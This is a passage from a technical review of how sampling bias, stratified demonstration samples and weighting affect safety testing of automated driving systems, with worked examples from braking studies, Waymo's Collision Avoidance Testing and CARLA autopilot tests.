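A developer might hope that the bias will shrink as the collection grows. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it doesn't. Meng replaces the selection chance with the simple fact of whether each member of the population was recorded (1) or not (0), which makes the formula exact for any sample, random or otherwise. It then splits into three factors:

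sample mean − population mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation across the population between being recorded and the outcome, *f* is the fraction of the population recorded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. Collecting more data increases *f*, but the error disappears only when *f* reaches 1. In a random sample, *ρ* is zero on average and its typical size shrinks as the population grows, but an availability sample has no random selection to keep *ρ* small.

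Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. Using a large survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and preferring Donald Trump. A correlation that small would be negligible in most research, but here it means that the answers of 2.3 million people, around 1% of eligible voters, estimate Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

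Collecting more conflicts also narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias. If the filters in the example act on 100,000 conflicts instead of 1,000, the developer ends up with 5,600 reconstructed conflicts instead of 56. The score is still 85%, but the usual 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 76–94% to 84–86% and no longer includes the true rate of 91%. Measured by mean squared error, the 5,600 conflicts are about as informative as 21 drawn at random.

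More recording can help if it changes the filters. For example, storing all the video from a junction and having people watch all of it would remove the trigger's influence there, while running the same trigger for ten more years would not.

### Crashes made from near-crashes and everyday driving

The numbers in the example are invented, and real selection chances are unknown almost by definition. Testing the same safety system on data from several sources can show whether the source matters in practice. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, did this for automated emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. This technology is simpler than an ADS, but the sampling problem is the same.

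The researchers' reference was GIDAS, a German project that investigates about 2,000 crashes a year around Hannover and Dresden. It supplied 134 rear-end crashes between cars on motorways, for which investigators had reconstructed the last seconds before impact. The researchers compared these with artificial crashes from two other sources. One was rear-end near-crashes from SHRP 2. The other was highD, a set of drone videos of 110,000 vehicles on six stretches of German motorway, almost all driving normally. From highD the researchers took moments when a car braked at 2 m/s² or more with another car no more than five seconds behind.

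To turn such an event into a crash, the researchers removed the following driver's reaction. From the moment the car in front began to brake, the following car kept its speed until it hit, as though its driver had fallen asleep. They then simulated every crash again with each of two braking systems. The basic system braked at the last moment when braking could still prevent the crash. The other, designed to avoid needless interventions, waited until the driver could no longer steer comfortably around the car in front.

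| | Reconstructed crashes (GIDAS) | Made from near-crashes (SHRP 2) | Made from everyday driving (highD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes simulated | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Speed difference at the start up to 10 km/h | 13% | 75% | 89% |
| Avoided by the basic system | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Avoided by the cautious system | 75% | 85% | 89% |

Both systems did best on crashes made from everyday driving and worst on reconstructed ones. With the basic system, 16% of the reconstructed crashes still happened, compared with 3% of those made from highD. The artificial crashes also had much lower impact speeds, with and without the braking systems.

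The main reason seems to be that the sources contain different kinds of conflict. In both sets of artificial crashes, most of the following cars had been travelling at nearly the same speed as the car in front, which then braked. In more than half of the reconstructed crashes, the car in front was already slow or stationary, for instance at the end of a traffic jam, and did not brake. The other car came up behind it at speed. A drone hovering over a 420-metre stretch of motorway records very few such approaches unless a queue ends there. "Rear-end conflict" therefore covers two different tests for a braking system, and the available recordings contained mostly the easier one.

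GIDAS is easier to compare with highD than with SHRP 2, because GIDAS and highD both come from German motorways. The SHRP 2 events came from American roads of every type, and at least one car reached 60 km/h in only 42 of the 131, so some of the difference from GIDAS may be due to the country or the type of road. With samples of this size, the gap between 84% and 91% could also be partly chance. Olleja and colleagues describe those two rates as similar, and they found that when the car in front braked, SHRP 2 and GIDAS events left a comparable time before impact. They conclude that near-crashes may usefully complement crash data when comparing systems, but that a few tens of hours of normal driving are unsuitable for estimating how many crashes a system would avoid.

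In a later thesis that also tests the driver models in a United Nations regulation, Olleja is more negative and discourages using either source to generate crashes in this way. One argument is that a sleeping driver is close to the worst case. In related work by Bärgman and colleagues, a more realistic model, with drivers who glanced away or braked too gently, produced crashes about half as violent as those with unresponsive drivers. Realistic drivers would therefore have made the artificial crashes differ even more from the reconstructed ones.

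The reconstructed crashes are also a filtered sample, because GIDAS includes a crash only if investigators suspect that someone was injured. Olleja and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial crashes might resemble the milder crashes that this rule excludes. The 84% is therefore the best of the three estimates for crashes that injure people, which usually matter most, but it could be too low for rear-end crashes in general.

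### Conflicts lost in reconstruction

A simulator can replay a conflict only if the position of each road user is known at each moment. Olleja and colleagues began with 211 SHRP 2 near-crashes, of which 190 had complete data on the movements of both cars. They dropped 17 of these because the simulation produced no crash even with a sleeping driver, and 42 more because the car in front had braked several times, which did not suit their procedure. That left 131, or 62% of the original sample. With highD, they lost 361 of 739 events because the following car reached the end of the filmed stretch before it would have hit the car in front. Conflicts that developed slowly were presumably the most likely to be lost this way.

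Losses can be much heavier. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) used the 100-Car study, an American forerunner of SHRP 2 from the early 2000s, whose event database contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Because of missing values and inaccurate sensors, the researchers could reconstruct believable movements for only 11 crashes and 169 near-crashes, about a fifth of the total.

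The researchers wanted to compare measures that warn of a collision, and they needed some safe driving at the start of each event to count false alarms. They therefore kept only events that lasted at least six seconds, had no hard braking in the first three, and began with both vehicles moving faster than 3 m/s. They also excluded the few remaining crashes because their data were less reliable.

| Near-crash with a vehicle | Reconstructed | Used in the test |
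|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 119 | 47 |
| Behind | 30 | 17 |
| In an adjacent lane | 13 | 2 |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | 4 | 0 |
| Crossing at an intersection | 2 | 0 |
| In oncoming traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 66 |

The final sample contained no near-crashes involving a turning, crossing or oncoming vehicle. Only seven remained after reconstruction, and the rules for the warning test excluded all of them. The counts by type begin after reconstruction, so it is unclear whether such conflicts were rare in the original database or unusually hard to reconstruct. Poor sensor coverage to the sides is one plausible reason they might have been hard to reconstruct.

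Each rule was sensible for its purpose, but together they left a test in which 64 of 66 events involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. Jiao and colleagues designed their measure to work for all kinds of interaction, and they examined lane changes separately using highD. Their near-crash results provide good evidence about cars following one another but almost none about junctions. Someone who heard only that the measure was tested on "near-crashes from the 100-Car study" would probably assume a much broader test.

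### Road users that the software overlooks

Automatic detection software can search far more video than people could watch, but it does not find all road users equally well. Khalili and colleagues scored their system with F1, which combines the share of real conflicts it found with the share of its reported conflicts that were real. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.83 for conflicts between cars and pedestrians, 0.82 for those between cars, 0.79 for those with a bus or truck, and 0.76 for those between cars and cyclists. The five other methods they tested also did worst on cyclists, with scores from 0.54 to 0.68. The researchers attribute this to cyclists being smaller, less common, and more often hidden from view or lost by the tracking software.

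The system first scans a video quickly and then examines the most promising moments in detail. In one video, a car turned into the path of a cyclist almost three minutes in, but the cyclist showed up so weakly in the quick scan that the system never examined that moment. It examined a different moment and correctly reported that nothing had happened there. The system leaves out motorcycles altogether when the underlying detector has no category for them.

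This difference alone would not distort the road-user mix by much. F1 does not separate missed conflicts from false alarms, but suppose the scores were simply the shares of conflicts found. Cyclist conflicts would then make up 9.3% of the sample from the imaginary city, compared with 10% of all conflicts there. It matters more which cyclist conflicts are missed. A cyclist whom a roadside camera can barely see, in poor light or behind a van, may also be hard for an ADS to see. If so, a sample collected by such software would contain roughly the right number of cyclists but too few of the difficult ones, and counting road users would not reveal the problem.

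The definition of a conflict can also act as a filter. Khalili and colleagues count an encounter only if somebody visibly responds, such as by braking, yielding or swerving. This helps to exclude people who merely pass close to each other, but it also excludes cases where neither party noticed the other and they missed by luck. Guo and colleagues found that drivers react less often in crashes than in near-crashes, so conflicts without a reaction are probably a substantial part of what leads to real collisions.

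### The case for using what is available

The most common defence of availability samples is that there is often no alternative. Many countries have no database of reconstructed crashes, and recording enough crashes takes an enormous amount of driving. SHRP 2 captured 125 rear-end crashes in almost 4,000 vehicle-years of data. A developer preparing a braking system for a country without crash data may reasonably prefer American near-crashes to no data.

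Necessity is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't make the sample any less biased. Necessity can justify a rough estimate with a wide margin of error, and the margin has to allow for selection as well as for the number of events. The highD results give some idea of how wide that margin might be. They implied that the basic system would leave 3% of crashes unprevented, but it left 16% in the reconstructed cases.

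A second defence is that early work needs only some real events. An engineer does not need a representative sample to find out whether the software runs, whether it brakes for a cyclist at all, or why it failed in a particular case. Olleja and colleagues accept even drone videos of ordinary traffic for work on assessment methods, where the exact size of the benefit is not the main concern.

The defence is weaker when engineers use the same events to choose between designs, which also happens early on. In the braking study, the two systems ranked in the same order on all three sources, which is encouraging, but the size of the difference varied. The cautious system left 55% more crashes than the basic one in the GIDAS data, 66% more in the SHRP 2 data, and almost four times as many in the highD data. The sources also differed in how much the caution reduced interventions. When the researchers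 ran the systems on the original events, in which the drivers had avoided a crash, the basic system intervened in 28 of the 131 SHRP 2 near-crashes and the cautious one in about 25. On highD, both intervened in the same four of 378 events, all in slow traffic jams. A team with only the highD drone data would have seen many more crashes with the cautious design and no benefit, and would probably have abandoned it. With the SHRP 2 near-crashes, the team would have had to weigh the additional crashes against the reduction in interventions.

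Developers can make an availability sample more useful by reporting results separately for each class of conflict. In the worked example, the overall score moves from 91% to 71% to 85%, but the ADS avoids 99% of collisions in mild conflicts and 60% in severe ones at every stage. If the developer knows from another source that one conflict in five is severe, it can weight the class results to recover the true 91%. This works only if the filters do not favour easier conflicts within each class, as they may when cameras can barely see a cyclist. It also requires at least a few events in every class, so weighting cannot correct for the turning and crossing conflicts missing from the 66 near-crashes in the warning test.

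## Stratified samples chosen to demonstrate a method

To make sure a test set includes turning and crossing conflicts, a developer can divide conflicts into strata, such as cars turning across the ADS's path or pedestrians stepping out from behind a van, and pick events until each stratum reaches a quota set in advance. The quotas in this stratified demonstration sample depend on what the developer wants to show, so they need not reflect how often each type of conflict occurs on the road.

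Stratified probability sampling also fixes the number of events per class, so it is easy to confuse with choosing a demonstration sample. Suppose the imaginary city has a list of its 100,000 conflicts a year, and a researcher draws 100 at random from each class of road user. Each vehicle conflict in the sample then represents 850 real ones, each cyclist conflict 100 and each pedestrian conflict 50. The researcher uses these weights to estimate the result for the whole city. An engineer building a demonstration sample might also end up with 100 of each, but would choose them because they are difficult, instructive or easy to stage on a test track. The engineer could still divide 85,000 by 100, but the resulting weight would mean little, because nobody knows how the 100 chosen vehicle conflicts relate to the other 84,900. A confidence interval would also mean little, because it describes how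 much the result would vary between random draws, and the engineer did not choose the conflicts at random.

### How many events to take from each class

Equal allocation gives every class the same number of events. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the built-in autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in 1,024 simulated conflicts. Half were with another vehicle and half with a pedestrian or cyclist. The autopilot collided in 38 of the 512 vehicle conflicts (7.4%) and 89 of the 512 others (17.4%). (The figures need some caution, since one scenario in the paper's summary has both a collision and a minimum distance of 30 metres.)

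Proportional allocation gives each class the same share of the runs as it has of the population. In the imaginary city, where 85% of conflicts are between vehicles, 870 of the 1,024 runs would cover these conflicts and 154 would cover those with pedestrians and cyclists. Every event then has the same weight, so the plain average estimates the overall rate.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician whose 1934 paper compared random and purposive selection, makes the estimate of the overall rate as precise as possible for a given number of events. If *n* is the total number of events, class *i* receives

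*n*ᵢ = *n* × *N*ᵢ*S*ᵢ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ,

where *N*ᵢ is the number of events of that class in the population and *S*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the outcome within the class. For a collision rate *p*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ is √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)), which is greatest when half the events end in a collision. Large classes therefore get more tests, and so do classes whose outcomes are hard to predict.

With the CARLA autopilot's collision rates and random draws from the imaginary city, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

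| Allocation | Vehicle runs | Pedestrian and cyclist runs | Error of overall rate | Error of pedestrian and cyclist rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 512 | 512 | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| Proportional | 870 | 154 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Neyman | 816 | 208 | 0.87 | 2.6 |

Equal allocation is the best of the three for comparing classes or finding a weakness in a small one, but it estimates the overall rate less precisely. Neyman allocation is barely better than proportional here because the two collision rates are not very different. It helps much more when a few conflicts are far more dangerous than the rest. In the earlier example of an ADS that avoids 99% of collisions in mild conflicts and 60% in severe ones, severe conflicts make up 20% of the population, but Neyman allocation would give them 55% of the tests. With that allocation, 56 tests would give the same precision as 100 under proportional allocation.

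*S*ᵢ depends on results the developer does not have yet, so the developer has to guess it or run a pilot test. The best allocation also changes with each version of the software, and the best one for counting collisions may be poor for counting serious injuries. Proportional allocation is a reasonable choice when the developer knows the population shares but little about the likely results.

### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

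Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing programme, which Kusano and colleagues described in 2022, is a large stratified demonstration sample of 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Waymo's engineers began with terms for describing conflicts, covering the kinds of road user, where each one starts and finishes, the traffic signals, the road layout and the manoeuvres. They combined these terms systematically and removed combinations that the ODD excluded or that could not lead to a conflict, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then checked the list against national crash databases, SHRP 2, dashcam footage and Waymo's own recordings. They also considered factors that might make a conflict harder for the system, such as a hidden road user, a steep hill or a low sun.

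The engineers carried over suitable scenarios from Chandler to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, then looked for situations those scenarios missed. People on scooters or skateboards passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often in the new areas, and the existing scenarios did not adequately cover riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk. Double-parked vehicles were also more common, so the engineers added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a box truck. They usually staged a scenario on a closed track, recorded the sensor data and replayed it in simulation. Sometimes they changed the other road users' positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent.

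Each of the 35 groups combines a type of conflict with a type of conflict partner. One group, for vehicles cutting across at right angles, contains left turns, right turns and straight crossings. Pedestrians and cyclists were the partners in 48% of all scenarios and vehicles in 52%, but these shares resulted from the engineers' choices and don't estimate the mix on the road.

In each group, the ADS had to match or beat NIEON ("non-impaired and eyes on the conflict"), a reference model of an attentive human driver. The comparison counted collisions and also events with a substantial predicted risk of serious injury. The threshold for a substantial risk was 10% for most pedestrians and cyclists, but 1.5% for children. The model also reacted faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which made the standard stricter there. No real driver is always this attentive, and in simulations of reconstructed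 fatal crashes the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The engineers set the number of scenarios in each group according to how well the group could distinguish good driving from bad. They ran the reference model with several response times and used a z-test, which tests for a difference in proportions, to see whether its collision rate changed by more than chance would explain. If it didn't, they added scenarios. Suppose the model collided in 10% of a group's scenarios at its normal response time and in 15% when it responded slightly more slowly. About 140 scenarios would be enough to detect that difference at the 5% significance level. If the slower model collided in only 12%, the group would need about 865. Like Neyman allocation, this procedure assigns more scenarios to conflicts whose outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't account for *N*ᵢ, the number of such conflicts on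 the road.

For the same reason, Kusano and colleagues saw little point in adding many scenarios that the reference driver would easily avoid or could not avoid at all. They assumed that the ADS and the reference driver would have the same outcome in these scenarios, which would leave the comparison unchanged. This seems safe for unavoidable collisions but less so for easy conflicts, since an ADS may handle a hard case and fail an easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a system "rational" if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. They tested eight openly available autopilots for rationality and for consistency from one point in a manoeuvre to the next, and most did not satisfy both. Waymo's engineers relied on other methods to find such failures, including simulations in which new software drives through large amounts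 of recorded traffic.

Because the scenarios were chosen for their difficulty, a group's collision rate is also not the rate for ordinary conflicts of that type. Multiplying each group's rate by its frequency on the road would therefore not forecast crashes, even if the frequencies were known exactly.

Later accounts present this testing as one part of a larger assessment. Waymo (2025) describes readiness criteria for deciding, before deployment, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo told the US Senate that it has 12 methodologies with internal acceptance criteria and that no single one captures overall safety. The reference driver has also changed. Waymo (2026) introduces ReD, a model developed with Delft University of Technology on the same theoretical framework as NIEON and designed to be more realistic.

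### In what sense the set is representative

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the scenario database "converges to a representative set of responder role scenarios" for an ODD. The scenarios are not weighted by how likely they are to occur, so "representative" cannot mean that the set reflects how often each scenario occurs on the road.

The paper uses "representative" in two of the senses that Kruskal and Mosteller identified. A single scenario is representative as a "typical case" when it stands for many similar ones. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, the outcome is likely the same whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, so the engineers don't need to test every width. The whole set of scenarios is representative in the sense of coverage when it contains the kinds of conflict that the ADS "might reasonably encounter".

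"Converges" makes sense for coverage, because the engineers added scenarios whenever test driving produced a conflict with no counterpart in the database. The list of known types could only become more complete. Nothing in this process would bring the types' shares closer to those on the road, and the z-test could easily move them further away.

Kusano and colleagues checked the coverage against 419 events from test driving in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the ADS would otherwise have collided. The database had no suitable scenario for 106 of them (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. A quarter is a large gap after about six years of development, and it fits poorly with Waymo's claim of "comprehensive coverage of hazardous situations" in its public summary. However, the check included only events that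 the ADS would have handled badly, and unfamiliar conflicts are probably more common among these than among conflicts in general. The engineers also filled the gaps they found.

SAE International, an engineering society, scheduled a version of the paper by Kusano and colleagues for publication in April 2026. The revised abstract still emphasizes that the number of possible hazardous scenarios may be infinite. If it is, "full coverage" can only mean coverage of the defined classes of scenarios.

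### A limit on the rate or a reference driver

The programme's acceptance criterion draws on ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based evaluation of automated driving. The draft of the standard quoted by Kusano and colleagues describes two kinds of test objective. One sets an upper limit on how often the ADS may do something hazardous, such as less than once in a given number of hours. The other requires the ADS to prevent any accident that a reference driver, a model of a competent and careful human driver, would prevent.

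Let *e*ᵢ be the number of conflicts of type *i* per hour of driving, and *p*ᵢ the probability that the ADS collides in one. A limit *L* on collisions per hour requires

Σ *e*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ *L*,

which nobody can check without estimating every *e*ᵢ. If the reference driver collides with probability *r*ᵢ, the second objective can be written as

*p*ᵢ ≤ *r*ᵢ for every *i*,

and the frequencies are no longer needed.

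If the ADS is at least as good as the reference driver in every class, then Σ *e*ᵢ*p*ᵢ can't exceed Σ *e*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, whatever the values of *e*ᵢ. The ADS would have no more collisions than the reference driver in San Francisco, Chandler or anywhere else with the same kinds of conflict, however common each kind is. A demonstration sample can therefore support a claim that the ADS is no worse overall, even without weights. For this to work, the results must be correct within each class, the classes must cover the conflicts that matter, and both drivers must meet the same conflicts. The last requirement is doubtful because a driver's own behaviour affects which conflicts arise.

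The size of the difference still depends on the mix of conflicts, and if the ADS is worse in even one class, it will be worse overall for some mixes.

Taken literally, the reference-driver objective applies to each scenario separately. Kusano and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because their model has an unfair advantage. In every scenario, they simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and use the model's best result, while a real driver has to choose one. They therefore compare totals within groups of scenarios and describe the criterion as a combination of the two ISO objectives. It is much closer to the reference-driver objective, because it counts collisions per group of chosen scenarios rather than measuring a rate per hour.

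### Two planners tested on collections of scenarios

Academic researchers usually have fewer scenarios and less control over their selection. Two papers on "ethical" driving show how much these limits can leave unclear. Both concern ADS path planners designed to distribute risk fairly among road users, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) compares three planners. The ethical planner considers the total risk, how unequally it is distributed and the worst harm anyone might suffer. The selfish planner minimizes only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignores risk. The paper illustrates the ethical planner in selected situations, then reports results for all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing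 motion planners. Some of these scenarios were recordings, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. They came from towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China, but the paper does not report how many were handmade or how many involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The scenarios are therefore varied, but without numbers per class they are not really a stratified sample.

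Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users and found that the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, while the risk to the car itself was similar under both. The simulated accidents gave weaker support, since total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents.

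All three planners drove in the same scenarios, so the comparison is fair for that collection. The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because the highest risks probably came mostly from the handmade scenarios, and a collection with fewer pedestrians and cyclists would have had less risk to shift away from them. The abstract also claims "general applicability to various traffic situations". The 2,000 scenarios show that the planner can run in many settings, but the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out responsibility, one of the five ethical principles.

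A successor, EthicAR, replaces the hand-designed planner with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained it on 1,300 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested it on 75 others. The recordings come from six American cities and include difficult turns, merges and junctions. Li and Okhrin do not explain in the main text how they chose the 75 or give the mix of road users. If one in ten involved a pedestrian or cyclist, the test would have contained only seven or eight such scenarios.

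With the strictest limit on risk during training, the ethical version of EthicAR exposed other road users to an average risk of 0.071 on the paper's scale. The figure was 0.099 for the selfish version and 0.398 for a system trained without any term for risk. Li and Okhrin also conclude that consideration for others makes the car itself safer. This was true at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 compared with 0.031.

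Li and Okhrin then selected four recorded scenarios because each posed an ethical dilemma. In one, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the other systems tried to overtake. This usefully shows how EthicAR differs from the others, but four chosen cases are weak support for the paper's conclusion that EthicAR "consistently makes responsible decisions".

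The training procedure can use weights to correct for uneven sampling, but the 75 test scenarios have no such weights. High-risk moments are rare in recorded traffic, so during training the software replays the moments it can learn most from more often than they occurred. It selects each moment with a known probability, so it can apply weights to correct for the extra repetitions, much as a statistician would with a stratified probability sample.

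### Coverage indices

A developer can at least check that no known class is missing. The simplest coverage index is the fraction of listed classes with at least one event. More events in the same class don't change the index. A test set with 998 pedestrian conflicts, one cyclist conflict and one vehicle conflict has full coverage of the imaginary city's three classes, but its total variation distance from the city's mix is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

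Even finding out which classes are present takes work. Yildiz and colleagues developed SCOUT, a tool for driving datasets that takes about seven seconds to label a short scene with the types of conflict it contains, from a list of 68 in the SHRP 2 classification. Human annotators need 10 to 15 minutes per scene, so labeling the dataset's 90,000 scenes by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. The researchers therefore adapted a large vision-language model to label video frames, then trained SCOUT to reproduce the model's labels from data the car's software had already computed.

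A developer can calculate an index from SCOUT's labels. Errors in these labels matter most for rare classes. About one in five of the positive labels for conflicts with turning vehicles was wrong. If a type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but SCOUT reports it by mistake in one scene out of a thousand, the developer would see about 90 examples and conclude that the type was covered. Somebody needs to watch at least a few of the scenes labeled as each rare class.

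The Scenario Coverage Index of Chandra Shekar and Arab measures a different kind of coverage. It divides the range of each of five parameters into bins: seven for the car's speed, five for the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, eight for the angle of approach, nine for the initial distance and six for the time of appearance. It then averages the share of bins tested for each parameter. Every bin appeared somewhere in the 1,024 runs, so the result was

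(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0,

which the paper describes as "100% parameter space coverage".

This overstates what the runs covered. The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, of which 1,024 runs can include at most 7%. Nine well-chosen runs could get a perfect score, since no parameter has more than nine bins. A set with a perfect score could therefore miss the combination of a fast car, a short distance and a running child, even if each occurred separately. The paper also reports that the runs included 87% of the combinations judged critical, which is more informative, but it does not say how many combinations were judged critical.

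Two of the five parameters describe a pedestrian or cyclist and have no obvious meaning in the half of the runs that involved only vehicles. The type of conflict is not a parameter, so removing every cut-in could leave the score at 1.0. The index allows for weights, but these reflect how important a parameter is for collision risk, not how often its values occur on the road.

### Separate results and pooled scores

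The main strength of a stratified demonstration sample is that it includes enough cases from rare classes to examine them. If a class accounts for one conflict in a thousand, a proportional sample of 13,000 conflicts would contain about 13 from that class. Dividing the same sample equally among 35 classes would give each about 370, enough to detect even a fairly small weakness.

Separate results for each group also prevent a good average from hiding a failure. In one Waymo release, performance fell in a group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car, although it still met the criterion. Kusano and colleagues traced the drop to the new software braking earlier and harder, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new behaviour led to more simulated collisions, but they judged it more cautious and did not change the software. That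 decision is debatable, but with only a single overall score for 13,000 scenarios, the engineers might never have noticed the change.

It is a misuse of a stratified sample to pool the groups and present the result as the system's collision rate. In the CARLA test by Chandra Shekar and Arab, the pooled rate was 12.4%, halfway between the rate for vehicles and the rate for pedestrians and cyclists, because each class had half the runs. With the imaginary city's mix, the same results would give 8.9%. A tester could obtain almost any figure between 7.4% and 17.4% by changing only the number of runs in each class. The paper reports both class rates, which readers need in order to see how the mix affects the pooled rate.

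Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software tested in the simulator. The leaderboard combines failures in routine, critical and abnormal situations, with no explanation of how the number of tests of each kind relates to how often those situations occur on the road. Two systems could swap places in the ranking just because the organizers included more junctions and fewer motorway merges.

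The Leaderboard also mixes different kinds of failure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that the Leaderboard did not separate dangers the tested vehicles could have avoided from those they could not, and that it missed hazards that more targeted tests revealed. Li and colleagues cite a count in which 25 of 104 accidents in Leaderboard scenarios were not the fault of the software under test. Repetition can also distort totals. Another method, DoppelTest, generated 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, but Li and colleagues report that only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in details irrelevant to the tested car, so the 16% failure rate largely reflected the same few situations.

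When judging whether the software has failed, Li and colleagues would exclude conflicts in which another driver breaks the rules, such as by running a stop sign. This avoids blaming the software for impossible situations, but it also removes many conflicts that a competent driver could resolve. Waymo's use of a reference driver seems better. Conflicts such as a car running a red light stay in the test. If neither the ADS nor the reference driver can avoid a collision, it adds one to both totals for the group, so it does not count against the ADS. If only the ADS collides, only its total rises, although better results elsewhere in the group can offset this.

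Li and colleagues describe a test matrix, a table that links each test case to a driving situation and its outcome. Researchers can use it to present results without a pooled score. But Li and colleagues find that most papers that use one do not make clear how difficult the cases were or how the researchers decided the list was complete.

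## Sampling and weighting to real-world frequencies

To estimate how an ADS would perform on real roads, a tester has to combine the results for different kinds of conflict in their real-world proportions. The most direct way is to sample conflicts in those proportions. For the imaginary city, a proportional sample of 120 conflicts would contain 102 between vehicles, 12 with a cyclist and 6 with a pedestrian, and the average result would need no weighting.

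Six conflicts show very little about how the system responds to pedestrians, so a tester may prefer to draw 40 conflicts from each class and correct the proportions afterwards with weights.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The correction starts from each conflict's chance of selection. If the tester draws 40 of the city's 85,000 vehicle conflicts at random, each has a chance of 40/85,000 and therefore a weight of 2,125. The weights are 250 for cyclist conflicts and 125 for pedestrian conflicts. The general formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians introduced in 1952:

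*T* = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ.

The sum runs over the sampled conflicts, *π*ᵢ is the probability that conflict *i* enters the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the system avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. *T* estimates how many collisions the system would avoid in the whole population, and dividing it by the population size gives the estimated rate. The estimate is right on average because conflict *i* adds *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ with probability *π*ᵢ, for an average contribution of *y*ᵢ. For this to work, every conflict must have some chance of selection, and the tester must know that chance.

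In the following illustrative example, two invented methods, A and B, face the same 120 conflicts.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle conflicts avoided | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Cyclist conflicts avoided | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Pedestrian conflicts avoided | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Pooled, without weights | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| At road shares of 85, 10 and 5% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
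| At injury shares of 40, 20 and 40% | 82% | 88% |

For method A, the estimated number of collisions avoided in the city is 38 × 2,125 + 32 × 250 + 28 × 125 = 92,250 out of 100,000. Method A is therefore ahead when the results are weighted by how often each type of conflict occurs on the road, although B avoided more collisions in the sample. The last row is for a tester interested in conflicts that would otherwise cause a serious injury, in a town where 40% of these involve another vehicle, 20% a cyclist and 40% a pedestrian. With those weights, B is ahead again.

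With so few conflicts, none of these differences is statistically clear. The standard error of a weighted rate is the square root of

Σ *W*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ,

where *W*ᵢ is the population share of class *i*, *p*ᵢ the avoidance rate and *n*ᵢ the number of conflicts tested. At road shares, A leads by 2.5 percentage points, but if the two methods had faced independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. The gaps of 6.7 points in the pooled results and 6 points at injury shares are each less than one and a half times their standard errors.

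Both methods faced the same conflicts, so a tester who knows which ones each method avoided can compare the methods more precisely. In the most favourable case, the worse method in each class fails whenever the better one does. The two larger gaps would then be more than twice their standard errors, but the road-share gap would still be smaller than its standard error of 3 points. With independent samples, a tester would need about 1,900 conflicts per method, divided equally among the classes, to make a lead of 2.5 points clear.

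Weighting also reduces the information in the sample. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each event. When weighted to road shares, the 120 conflicts are equivalent to about 54 equally weighted ones, because the 40 vehicle conflicts carry 85% of the weight. When weighted to injury shares, they are equivalent to 111.

If the tester doesn't know the share of conflicts in each class, A's overall rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and B's anywhere from 85% to 90%, before allowing for chance. But rough knowledge of the shares may be enough to choose between them. On these class results, A has the higher rate if more than three-quarters of conflicts are between vehicles, and B does if less than two-thirds are. The tester needs more exact shares only between those limits, where the order depends on the balance of cyclists and pedestrians.

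### Post-stratification

When nobody knows the selection chances, a tester can still weight the class results by outside figures for each class's share, as in the earlier example of mild and severe conflicts:

weighted rate = Σ *W*ᵢ *p*ᵢ.

Statisticians call this post-stratification. For method A the sum is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9225, as before. But without a random draw, the result is reliable only if selection did not favour easier or harder conflicts within a class.

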